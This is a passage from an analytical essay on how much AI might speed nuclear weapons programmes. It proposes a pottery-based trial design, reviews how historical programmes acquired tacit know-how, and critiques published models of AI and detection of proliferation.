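People in the source-only group could ask the AI anything until they first switched on the kiln, and could keep their notes after that. Those in the accelerator-only group would get access to the AI once they had recorded a failed firing, and it would have instructions to discuss only that result and the next test.

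Success at the first firing would measure the source role by itself, because nobody has a failure to diagnose yet. To measure the accelerator role, the researchers would compare people who had the same help beforehand. The no-AI and accelerator-only groups are alike until the first failure, provided that nobody knows in advance what help will follow. Any difference in how quickly they recover would then come from the AI's help with failures. Comparing recovery in the source-only and accelerator-only groups would be misleading, because good instructions would have spared some of the source-only group an early failure, and those who still failed might be weaker potters or have harder faults to fix.

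The separation could not be perfect, because an AI that explains a failure also passes on some general know-how. Raters who did not know which group each participant was in could classify each piece of advice as general know-how or help with trial and error. The researchers could also run a second version in which everyone starts with an excellent written guide. If help after failures still made a difference, it would be doing more than repeating what the guide had already provided.

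The researchers should record the time before the first firing, the number of firings, the time between them and the final success rate, since AI's two roles, supplying know-how and aiding trial and error, affect these measures differently. A last firing without AI would show how much skill each person had kept.

The number of people the trial needs would depend largely on the task. Half the participants would get each kind of help, so its average effect could be estimated by comparing them with the other half. If help raised success from 50 to 65 per cent, about 330 people would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the task were as hard as Active Site's core sequence and help raised success from 6 to 12 per cent, the trial would need about 700. Testing whether the two kinds of help strengthen or replace each other would take about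 1,300 people, assuming an interaction of 15 percentage points on the easier task.

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run. METR's post says that most of the cost was fixed and that adding another model for existing participants would be simple. Adding groups is harder because each one needs more people, but a kiln and a few hundred test tiles cost far less than a biology laboratory.

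## How earlier nuclear programmes closed their craft gaps

A few historical cases roughly resemble the glazing trial, although countries can't be randomly assigned blueprints or advisers as the trial would assign them to potters. The Soviet Union had stolen documents but no contact with the people who wrote them. Britain had former members of the original team, and a new American laboratory had the complete files of an older one.

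The fullest comparison of these cases is the 1995 paper by MacKenzie and Spinardi, which also appears in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. They drew on published histories and on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, and concluded that weapons knowledge either passed from person to person or had to be reinvented locally. Within a laboratory, newcomers learned by working beside experienced designers. Countries mostly had to reinvent the craft, even when they set out to copy an existing weapon.

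| Programme | Start | First test | Years | Designers from an earlier programme? | Tried to copy an earlier weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | No |

India took about ten years to reach its 1974 test, and South Africa took about eight to have a usable weapon. Neither of the two programmes that tried to copy the original was faster than it, though one would expect them to be if documents carried most of the know-how. But these times include producing the nuclear material, which usually took far more people and money than designing the weapon, so they can't show how long the craft itself took to learn.

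### A task that looked easy on paper

Some of the physicists behind the first atomic bomb expected turning the nuclear material into a weapon to be the easy part. Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, had advised him not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too simple. The first plan for the laboratory, from autumn 1942, had room for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, it had about 3,000 technical staff. Part of the growth came from a decision to do extra materials work on the site, but much of it was due to engineering problems that the physicists had taken for simple practical matters. The virologists who overestimated Active Site's novices made a similar mistake.

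The Los Alamos staff had no earlier weapon to learn from, but they brought craft skills from outside weapons work. Dennis points out that almost every technically minded American man of the period had built amateur radios. The hobby taught them to solder and read circuit diagrams, and gave them years of practice at diagnosing faults, such as a bad vacuum tube, on cheap and harmless equipment.

Later designers learned largely from their predecessors. Laboratory staff told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a newcomer with a suitable physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried to write a classified textbook on the subject but couldn't, because it was "too dynamic". Some interviewees had a motive for stressing unwritten skill, since the need for it was an argument against a ban on nuclear testing. But the minority who favoured a ban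 did not deny that unwritten skill was important, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who had more reason to defend what programs could do.

In the 1960s, Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, secretly tested whether a few capable physicists without any of this training could produce a credible weapon design from unclassified information alone. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the test, known as the Nth Country Experiment. Livermore chose three recent PhDs because they knew nothing about weapon design.

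The three did produce a design, but only on paper. The experiment therefore tested the part of the work that Wigner had thought easy and left out the manufacturing and testing that had made Los Alamos grow from a few dozen people to thousands. The Virology Capabilities Test has a similar limit. The three also had Livermore's experts to judge their design. A country starting from nothing would have had no one to tell it whether its design was sound.

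### The same source, on paper and in person

The Soviet and British bomb programmes come closest to a comparison between learning from documents and learning from a person, because both drew on Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist. Fuchs belonged to the British team at Los Alamos and passed what he learned to Soviet intelligence. After the war he worked on the British bomb. As Dennis points out, Britain had Fuchs in person, while the Soviet Union had only the documents he provided.

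*Notes on Dark Sun*, a set of extracts from Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes a 1944 Soviet letter that mentions a new batch of about 3,000 pages of documents. A physicist who joined the Soviet atomic espionage department after the war found about 10,000 pages in its safes.

Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, decided that copying the American weapon would be safer than using his own team's design. When he asked for 70 people to staff a new design centre, officials asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Khariton said the material from Fuchs did not substantially reduce the experimental work, because his staff still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. They had particular trouble with production, and in 1948 an experienced mechanical engineer became Khariton's deputy and took charge of the engineering.

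The documents did save some effort. Together with the account that the American government published in 1945, they gave the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had. An adviser helps the potter in the same way, by ruling out most of the possible causes before she runs a test. The project still took four years, so even excellent documents did not make the work quick. Nobody knows how long it would have taken without the documents, and Khariton had reason to give his own staff the credit.

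More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. An American law ended the collaboration in 1946, and they had to leave their written records behind, so some of them compiled a manual from memory. They hoped it would let Britain duplicate the American bomb without repeating "all the laborious Los Alamos work", but it mostly did not. They could list the parts, explain the principle and describe what the finished product should be like, but their experience did not cover every area of the work, and this knowledge was not enough to make the bomb. In 1944, British planners had imagined an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people. By early 1952, the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. The bomb Britain tested that year differed from the one it had set out to copy.

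Britain's programme took a year longer than the Soviet Union's, although Britain had more personal contact with the original work and the Soviet Union relied more on documents. Priorities probably explain much of the difference. Stalin gave his project enormous resources, while other parts of the British state were reluctant to release skilled staff, so the comparison can't show whether documents or personal contact helped more. It does suggest that participants in the original work can pass on only the parts they did themselves, and that a programme with a direct participant still has to reinvent a great deal.

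Two Soviet weapons designers spent time in China before the Soviet Union withdrew its experts in 1960, but their Chinese counterparts remembered them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". The Soviet designers left behind some shredded but legible papers, which proved useful. The Soviet Union was more generous in other areas, and gave general training to thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers. Even so, the Chinese designers had to work without guidance from anyone who had built a weapon before.

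### Livermore's first two tests

The Livermore laboratory opened in California in September 1952. Its cleared staff had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but only a few of them had designed a nuclear weapon. Its first two tests, in March and April 1953, both failed, and the first explosion was so weak that the tower holding the device remained standing. In April 1954, its first hydrogen bomb test produced less than a tenth of the expected explosive power. Its first successful test was in March 1955.

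Livermore's case is easier to interpret than the others because its staff could use nuclear material that the United States already had and did not spend years building an industry first. They still needed two and a half years from the laboratory's opening to a successful test. Dennis concludes that they lacked tacit knowledge and skill that the files could not provide. Relations between the two laboratories were also tense, which made it harder for Livermore's staff to ask the people who had written the files.

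However, Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos. Its designers wanted completely different weapons and tried new materials and techniques. Livermore's failures are therefore better evidence of how hard it is to do something new without experience than of how much the documents lacked.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also acknowledge that the first tests of the programmes abroad all seem to have succeeded, including those of countries that had little or no contact with earlier designers. This counts against their view, because if the craft could pass only from person to person, at least some of these tests should have failed. But the successful tests followed years of experiments on components, and most of the failures happened in those experiments, where outsiders did not see them.

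### Designs and equipment from abroad

Pakistan reportedly received more help than any of these countries. Dennis, who relies on news reports, writes that in 1982 China gave it blueprints for a bomb and enough enriched uranium for two. He thinks this did little to speed up Pakistan's development of its own weapon, because its engineers still had to learn how to build one. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that Pakistan took several years to master the design, although China had already tested it successfully. They quote an unnamed American official who said that a "cookbook design doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". The evidence is thin, since it comes from officials and journalists describing a secret programme. It also does not show how long Pakistan would have needed without the blueprints, which may have saved years.

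Outside help can also slow a programme. Alexander Montgomery argues this about A. Q. Khan's network in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole plans from the European company Urenco for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and Urenco had already abandoned the design. They also did not explain why Urenco's engineers had made particular choices, much as the equations for the TEA laser part did not explain how little precision it needed.

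Pakistan gave up work on a simpler machine of its own to follow the stolen plans. Montgomery cites an estimate by R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, that the resulting design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two years for countries that developed simple machines themselves. Part of that difference comes from choosing a harder design and part from lacking its makers' know-how, but the estimate does not separate them. The two are linked for a learner, because someone without experience has trouble judging whether a detailed plan is worth following. A source that supplies a poor plan can therefore increase the number of attempts a learner needs.

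Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Libya and Iran, and said that they did not have the infrastructure, trained staff or know-how to use it. The buyers' reliance on the same parts also helped American and British intelligence trace and expose the network. North Korea chose a better design than the other buyers and was probably making the parts itself by 2009, although its first nuclear test, in 2006, did not depend on them.

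Montgomery notes that governments transferred sensitive nuclear technology to other countries at least fourteen times between 1958 and 2002, with limited success. He adds that states that look for help are often the least able to use it. The record is therefore hard to interpret, because a weak programme may ask for more help and also take longer for reasons unrelated to it.

Iraq's nuclear programme is a test of whether bought equipment can replace skill, as the PCR machine did in biology laboratories. The programme began in the mid-1970s and had plenty of money, a relatively large technical workforce, a thorough collection of published research, and a lot of equipment from Western companies. International inspectors examined it in detail after the 1991 Gulf War and found that it had not yet produced a weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute this partly to a shortage of skilled people,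 and note that Iraq still had to develop much of the technology itself. But an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also destroyed the reactor on which the programme may have depended, and experts disagreed about how close it was to success by 1991.

### Countries that managed without help

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, gives the main evidence that countries can do much of this work alone. He argues that nearly all states could develop a basic gas centrifuge without foreign help, citing the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and formerly secret American and British government studies. In an interview about the research, MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says that technology stopped being a barrier during the 1970s and 1980s. The 2014 article lists more than a dozen countries that developed centrifuges independently, some of which, such as Italy and Sweden,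 never built a weapon. Kemp and his colleagues also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries.

Kemp's findings are consistent with the claim that know-how must either pass between people or be reinvented. They suggest that reinventing the centrifuge is easier than most governments assumed. Centrifuge developers could draw on decades of progress in ordinary engineering and manufacturing. The findings concern the production of nuclear material, not weapon design, so they offer little evidence about the craft that Livermore lacked.

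According to Kemp, the hard part that remains is running a research and development programme. He thinks political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions held back Libya and possibly Iraq. Running such a programme includes deciding what to try, recording what happened, admitting failure and moving people to the problem that matters, which are largely the steps of trial and error. If Kemp is right, a country trying to build centrifuges depends more on its ability to learn from its own failures than on the documents it can obtain.

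*Spreading Temptation*, an article in the journal *International Security*, analyses more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It finds that countries that received peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially when they also faced security threats.

Both this result and Montgomery's could be true. Civilian cooperation trains engineers and gives them years of practice, while Khan's customers mostly received plans and parts. Dennis thinks India and Israel transferred some knowledge from their civilian programmes to their weapons work, and MacKenzie and Spinardi call the nuclear power industry the most important source of relevant tacit knowledge outside weapons programmes. The two arguments also concern different outcomes, since *Spreading Temptation* examines whether countries eventually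 succeeded and Montgomery is mainly interested in whether help made them faster. A government that already wants a weapon may also sign more civilian agreements, which would produce some of the correlation even if the assistance contributed little.

### A skill spread over many groups

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, argues that the skill in weapons work is spread over many specialist groups, and that these groups have to relearn by trial and error how to work together. Histories of the work tend to focus instead on a few famous designers. Similarly, a restaurant that hires an excellent grill cook and an excellent pastry cook who have never met will still serve cold plates and late desserts for the first few weeks, because neither cook yet knows how long the other needs.

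In the late 1980s, according to interviews by MacKenzie and Spinardi, production plants sent Livermore's designers about 150 to 200 requests a month for each weapon system, asking whether a part with a small nick or scratch was still acceptable. Plant staff knew what had happened to the part, but the designers were better placed to judge whether it mattered. No specification could have covered every possible flaw in advance, so the two groups had to keep consulting each other.

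On this view, even a designer with perfect recall could not carry a programme's craft to another country, which fits the experience of the British team. The view also fits what happened after each country's first bomb, when the groups in its programme had already learned to work together. The United States took seven years to go from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb test. The Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China three, though France took eight. But the later countries also knew from the American test that a hydrogen bomb was possible, so teamwork alone does not explain their speed.

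### Slower, but seldom stopped

Dennis calls missing tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. He argues the delays are still valuable because they give other governments time to respond with diplomacy or economic pressure. MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, because it slows the work and makes others more likely to detect it before it is complete.

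If they are right, the main thing to watch is how fast a programme learns. An AI could matter a good deal without enabling any programme that would otherwise have failed, because shortening the work also shortens the time others have to respond. Even a small saving can remove a large share of that time. Suppose a baker needs 60 days to reproduce a rival's loaf, and the rival finds out on day 36. The rival then has 24 days to develop a better one. If an adviser cuts the baker's work by a fifth, to 48 days, and the rival finds out no earlier, the rival's time to respond halves to 12 days. If following the adviser meant asking around more or buying unusual ingredients, the rival might find out sooner and lose less of that time.

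The evidence behind this conclusion has serious weaknesses. Fewer than a dozen countries have built nuclear weapons, and the later programmes were secret, so historians know only the first five or so well. Countries also differed in their wealth, industry, urgency and political support, all of which affect how long a programme takes. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that these differences make it impossible to estimate how long the design work takes. They also accept that the missing knowledge may sometimes have been explicit, from metallurgy or engineering, and that the physicists hadn't learned it. In that case, a better library or a well-read adviser would have helped.

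Another weakness in the claim that missing know-how seldom stops a programme is that most well-documented programmes succeeded. A government that gave up early because its engineers were making no progress would have left few records, and might have presented the decision as a change of policy. The Libyan and Iraqi programmes stalled, but war, sanctions and politics also played a part, and nobody can say how much the lack of skill contributed. The successful programmes also aimed at lasting arsenals, so their history is a poor guide to what a less ambitious project would need.

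Montgomery expects AI, like earlier technologies, to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons, partly because it could help governments trying to stop a programme as well as the programme itself. This is a reasonable starting point, since earlier technologies did not lead to runaway proliferation. But most of the earlier help came as equipment and documents, so a Soviet engineer who could not reproduce a result in the stolen papers had no way to describe the problem and get a reply. An AI can reply, rightly or wrongly, so the record of stolen blueprints is a better guide to AI as a source of know-how than to AI as an accelerator.

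Individual experts are a closer comparison for AI in the accelerator role. Iran reportedly hired a former Soviet weapons scientist, which Dennis interprets as an attempt to buy tacit knowledge, but the outcome is unclear. Fuchs could answer his British colleagues' questions, and they still needed five years. Both men had worked in a weapons programme, whereas a public AI model would have broad engineering knowledge but little or no secret knowledge of weapons. It might have more in common with the mechanical engineer who joined Khariton in 1948, who had never built a nuclear weapon either. The project had thousands of pages of stolen documents but still needed someone who understood production.

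## How the comparison changes when attempts are few

A potter who ruins a bowl loses some clay and a few days, so she can usually try again. The engineers in these programmes could not do so after every failure, because several limits keep the number of attempts low in nuclear weapons work.

### Why attempts are scarce

Nuclear material is usually the tightest limit on attempts. Governments control it, inspectors account for it, and producing it takes a large industry. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, attribute much of the past success in detecting secret programmes to how hard this material is to acquire and how visible the large facilities are.

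A mistake can also injure or kill people who took years to train, so each attempt needs long preparation, and an accident can halt a programme.

Cost and slow results matter even to a rich country with decades of experience. In War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for American warheads, says that mock weapons for flight tests cost $1 million to $2 million each, even though they contain no nuclear material, and that the laboratories have to fit into the armed forces' crowded test schedule. Developing a warhead takes years, so engineers may wait a long time to learn whether an early decision was right.

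A secret programme also risks exposure whenever it does something others might notice. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, aims for a roughly 90 per cent chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. A government that fears discovery may therefore make fewer attempts than its material would allow.

These limits don't apply equally to every task, because much of a weapons programme is ordinary engineering, where people can fail many times. The arithmetic below covers only tasks that allow few attempts.

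### When material sets the cap

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, only K attempts are possible, and failures teach nothing. The chance of at least one success is then

1 − (1 − p)^K

Suppose a potter has enough clay for three bowls and can't get more because the quarry has closed. If each bowl has a 10 per cent chance of coming out well, she has a 27 per cent chance of making at least one good bowl. If advice before she starts raises the chance for each bowl to 30 per cent, her overall chance rises to 66 per cent. With enough clay for 30 bowls, she would have a 96 per cent chance without the advice, so it could add at most four percentage points. Good advice therefore helps her much more when clay is short.

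Faster analysis does not change K, because it doesn't produce more clay. If each firing takes 6 days to run and 4 to analyse, three firings take 30 days. With an AI that cuts each analysis to one day, she finishes in 21 days, but her chance of a good bowl is still 27 per cent.

Working faster does help if she would run out of time before she ran out of clay. With plenty of clay and 100 days before an exhibition, she could fit in 10 firings without the AI and 14 with it. Her chance of success would rise from 65 to 77 per cent, even though each firing would be no more likely to work.

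Speed can also matter to someone who has a fixed number of attempts and wants to keep the work private. Suppose the bowl is a surprise present, and each day there is a 1 per cent chance that the recipient walks into the studio. If the potter needs all three firings, the chance that nobody walks in is 74 per cent over 30 days, and rises to 81 per cent if the AI's help shortens the work to 21 days, even if the bowl is no better.

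A limit on attempts also makes a fast but unreliable adviser less attractive, because the time saved no longer makes up for the lower accuracy. With unlimited tries, a quick AI that was right 35 per cent of the time matched a slower potter who was right half the time. If she can afford only three tries, she has an 88 per cent chance of fixing the fault using her own judgement and a 73 per cent chance following the AI's advice.

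### What each failure teaches

The formula assumes that her third bowl is no more likely to succeed than her first, which leaves out the main way an AI in the accelerator role could help. If each failure teaches her enough to raise p from 0.1 to 0.3 and then to 0.5, the chance that all three bowls fail is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 31 per cent. Her chance of at least one success is then about 69 per cent, slightly better than with the good instructions.

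The table compares the two kinds of help. In the last column, p stays at 0.5 after the second failure.

| Attempts possible | No help, no learning | Better instructions (p = 0.3 throughout) | Learning from failures (p = 0.1, 0.3, then 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 51% | 37% |
| 3 | 27% | 66% | 69% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% | 92% |

With only one bowl, help with failures comes too late. With two, better instructions are still well ahead, but from the third bowl onwards, learning from failures does better. The numbers are invented, and others would move the crossover point, but the source role would still have the advantage of improving the first attempt. A potter with both kinds of help, whose chance of success rose from 0.3 on the first bowl to 0.5 on the second and 0.7 on the third, would have about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success in three bowls.

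The table overstates the benefit of AI as an accelerator in one respect, because people also learn from failures without AI. If the potter could raise p from 0.1 to 0.15 and then 0.2 on her own, she would have a 39 per cent chance with three bowls. The AI would then add the 30 points between 39 and 69 per cent, and the rest of the gain would come from her own learning.

When attempts are capped, progress depends on how much each failure reveals. Suppose she faces the earlier glaze fault with 16 equally likely causes, but has enough clay for only three tests. Checking one cause at a time gives her about a 19 per cent chance of identifying the right one, while halving the list each time leaves her with two. But if each test has four distinguishable results, each pointing to a different quarter of the list, she needs only two tests. She might get such results by recording where on the bowl the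 glaze failed as well as whether it failed. Advice to do this would help her more than a suggestion to try a thinner coat, even if the advice took a week and the suggestion came instantly.

Misreading a failure also matters more when attempts are few. If the potter draws the wrong lesson from her first bowl and p stays at 0.1 for the second, she has used a third of her clay and learned nothing. She could repeat a doubtful test if she had clay for 30 bowls, but with clay for only three, she may have to act on a single result that could be due to chance.

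The automated laboratories described earlier are a poor guide when attempts are few, because nobody can look for patterns in three failures the way those systems did in thousands of results.

Bajema and Zarka (2025) argue in *Revolution or Evolution?* that today's AI tools need large amounts of relevant data, so some part of weapons work has to exist in digital form before AI can affect it directly. A programme that makes few attempts and keeps them secret produces little such data, and outsiders have even less. This lack of data is a strong objection to an AI trained on the results of one task, but a weaker one to a general language model. A general model can suggest causes for a single failure from what it has read about other machines and materials, though it may suggest the wrong ones.

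### The case that AI will outpace detection

People disagree about how much AI changes the spread of nuclear weapons. A 2024 commentary by the European Leadership Network makes one of the strongest claims, that people who lack the knowledge to produce nuclear material or toxic substances can acquire weapons capabilities with AI's help. This claim treats missing knowledge as the main obstacle. Knowledge can raise p, but it does not by itself provide the material for another attempt.

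Allison and Herzog make a more careful version of the argument. They accept that material limits what any design aid can achieve, but think AI may automate the transfer of tacit knowledge and improve states' ability to hide a programme faster than others get better at finding one. Their main reason is that language models are general-purpose. Many companies have a commercial reason to build models that are good at mathematics, coding and science, and some of that ability carries over to weapons design, even though no company has a commercial reason to build a tool for it.

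Their evidence that models can supply tacit knowledge is thinner. They cite models' rapidly improving performance on scientific tasks and Brent and McKelvey's disputed work on biology, but acknowledge that high test scores do not necessarily mean human competence. They wrote before Active Site's trial found little difference between novices with and without AI.

To structure the argument, Allison and Herzog propose a Relative Advantage Index:

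RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P(t) is the ability of a proliferator, a state trying to acquire nuclear weapons, to evade detection at time t, and D(t) is the rest of the world's ability to detect it. The index is P(t) minus D(t), so a negative value means detection has the advantage. The starting values are 20 for P and 50 for D, which make the index −30, to reflect the common view that detection is currently well ahead. The units have no meaning outside the model.

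P then grows quickly at first and levels off towards 120 in an S-shaped curve. D rises in steps, by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7, because governments have tended to improve detection in bursts after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991.

The model turns the gap into a probability that others detect a secret programme, which is about 98 per cent when the index is −10, 55 per cent when it is zero and 12 per cent when it is +10, and never falls below 10 per cent. Allison and Herzog also assume that states worldwide begin one secret programme every 20 years on average. They justify this partly on the grounds that about ten states have the technical knowledge but no weapons, and each might have a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a programme in any year.

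The model uses three rates of AI progress. In the "moonshot" version, governments make three much larger improvements to detection, in years 1, 3 and 6. In the "opportunism" version, the rate of new programmes can rise to as much as four times its starting level once the proliferator has a large lead. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years.

| AI scenario (doubling time) | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Opportunism | Moonshot and opportunism |
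|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited (36 months) | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive (25 months) | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative (7 months) | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that early investment in detection works well if AI progresses slowly or moderately. If it progresses very fast, they favour restricting the technology or reducing states' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons. In their model, when P is growing steeply, bringing a detection upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than doubling the upgrade's size does.

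### What the index leaves out

Because the detection probability drops sharply around zero, the results with ordinary detection depend almost entirely on when P overtakes D, a date the model derives from its assumption about the speed of AI progress. According to the model's equations, this happens after about 6.3 years in the limited scenario, 4.4 in the disruptive one and 1.1 in the transformative one. From then on, undetected programmes accumulate at roughly 0.045 a year (0.05 new programmes, of which 90 per cent escape detection). Multiplying this rate by the years left in the decade gives 0.17, 0.25 and 0.40 expected undetected programmes, almost the same as the published 0.17, 0.26 and 0.40.

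The transformative scenario takes its seven-month doubling time from the growth of some capabilities of leading AI systems and applies it directly to a state's ability to run a secret nuclear programme. This is questionable because it assumes that each improvement in the models immediately makes the state's engineers better at their work.

The ceiling on P represents limits on material and production, so it is the closest thing in the model to a cap on attempts. But it is set at 120, about twice the highest value D reaches with ordinary detection, which is 59. The other ceilings Allison and Herzog tested, from 100 to 140, are also far above 59. A ceiling below 50 would have kept detection ahead throughout the decade, however fast AI improved. Allison and Herzog therefore did not test the possibility that scarce material keeps proliferators behind, which is a large part of what the sceptics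 believe.

The article's formula also doesn't support its claim that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent halves the risk in the fastest scenarios. In the formula, this change lowers the share of programmes that can escape detection from 90 to 85 per cent, which reduces the expected number of undetected programmes by only about 6 per cent.

The main problem in comparing AI's two roles is that P combines know-how, equipment and concealment in a single number. An AI that gave better instructions and one that helped engineers interpret failures would both appear as a higher P. The model also treats a programme as successful if nobody detects it, regardless of how many attempts it can make or whether any of them works. Two states could have the same P even if one had material for a single attempt and the other for twenty, but the table of bowls suggests that they would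 benefit from quite different kinds of help.

A model that separated the roles would need at least the chance that the first attempt succeeds, the improvement after each failure, the number of attempts and the time each one takes. Nobody has good estimates of these for a real programme, and Allison and Herzog do not claim to have them. They describe the index as a heuristic and not a prediction, and say their settings for opportunism are "based on plausibility rather than precedent".

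### Doubts about absorbing the technology

Montgomery doubts that states can easily turn a new technology into progress on a weapon. He divides the spread of a technology into four stages. A new user gains access to the technology during diffusion, puts it into production or widespread use during adoption, and changes existing systems to accommodate it during integration. In stabilisation, other countries act to contain or reverse its effects.

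An AI model can pass through the first stage in minutes, since anyone with an account can use it. Montgomery's argument is mostly about the middle two stages, adoption and integration. Adoption depends partly on what he calls absorption capacity, which includes money, organisational maturity and the ability to focus and experiment. Integration can fail because a programme is too complex to reorganise, is badly governed or has leaders who do not want a weapon enough. He thinks a lack of clear motivation helps explain why Japan, Sweden, Switzerland and several other countries never went beyond exploring the idea.

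In these terms, the index treats diffusion as if it were integration. But Montgomery's argument also has a gap. He writes that complex technologies are hard to adopt partly because mistakes are "easy to make and difficult to diagnose". An AI in the accelerator role would help with diagnosis, so it might lower one of the barriers that he expects to limit its effect. He says little about this beyond mentioning that AI might speed up the development of components, and otherwise writes mainly about using AI to detect weapons programmes, which has had mixed results in pilot studies.

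Allison and Herzog reply to Montgomery that his historical cases concern hardware, whereas general-purpose AI is already everywhere, so most states probably have people who know how to use it. They compare this to Ukraine, where hobbyists who raced drones became the core of the military's drone operations.

The analogy supports part of their case, since a skill that people learned for fun can move quickly into military work, as amateur radio did at Los Alamos. But drone racers can crash cheap drones many times while learning, and the army needed the very skill they had practised. Someone good at using a chatbot has practised asking questions and judging answers. That would help an engineer learn more from each failure, but it would not give the engineer experience with nuclear material or more chances to gain it.

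Both sides describe a pattern in which governments tighten controls after a secret programme comes to light. Montgomery thinks this tends to restore the balance. Allison and Herzog worry about the delay before governments respond, which matters more if AI shortens the work. History so far supports Montgomery, but it includes no case in which the technology on one side improved as quickly as AI has.

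No reply published in 2026 appears to test the index or separate the two roles within it. *New Tools & Emerging Technologies*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, lists related work, including a new essay by the centre's Herzog on how AI is changing the politics of these weapons. The centre also brought more than 100 experts to Asilomar, California, in April 2026 and published principles for governing AI in nuclear and biological security. The principles cover what governments and companies should do and do not settle how much AI would help a programme.

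Bajema and Zarka's study, which the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation published in January 2026, is the closest thing to a separate assessment. Over a year, they reviewed the literature, interviewed and surveyed specialists, and held a workshop. They conclude that AI's effect on weapons of mass destruction is so far an evolution, not a revolution, and they title their discussion of nuclear weapons "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". They relied on expert judgement because there are few real cases to study, so their conclusion is better evidence of what specialists believe than of what AI can do. Specialists were badly wrong about Active Site's novices, though in that case they overestimated AI.

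AI has helped an established programme in at least one real case, at the American weapons laboratories. According to War on the Rocks, they used a commercial AI model to help design a flight test vehicle, which is not itself a weapon. Their engineers set the requirements, revised the design repeatedly with the model and made the final choice. The agency's head, who has reason to promote the project and reassure readers, says the work was much faster and cheaper than a traditional programme. But the laboratories already had experienced engineers and some of the world's most powerful computers, and an industry team still needed most of a year to get the model working in a secure environment.
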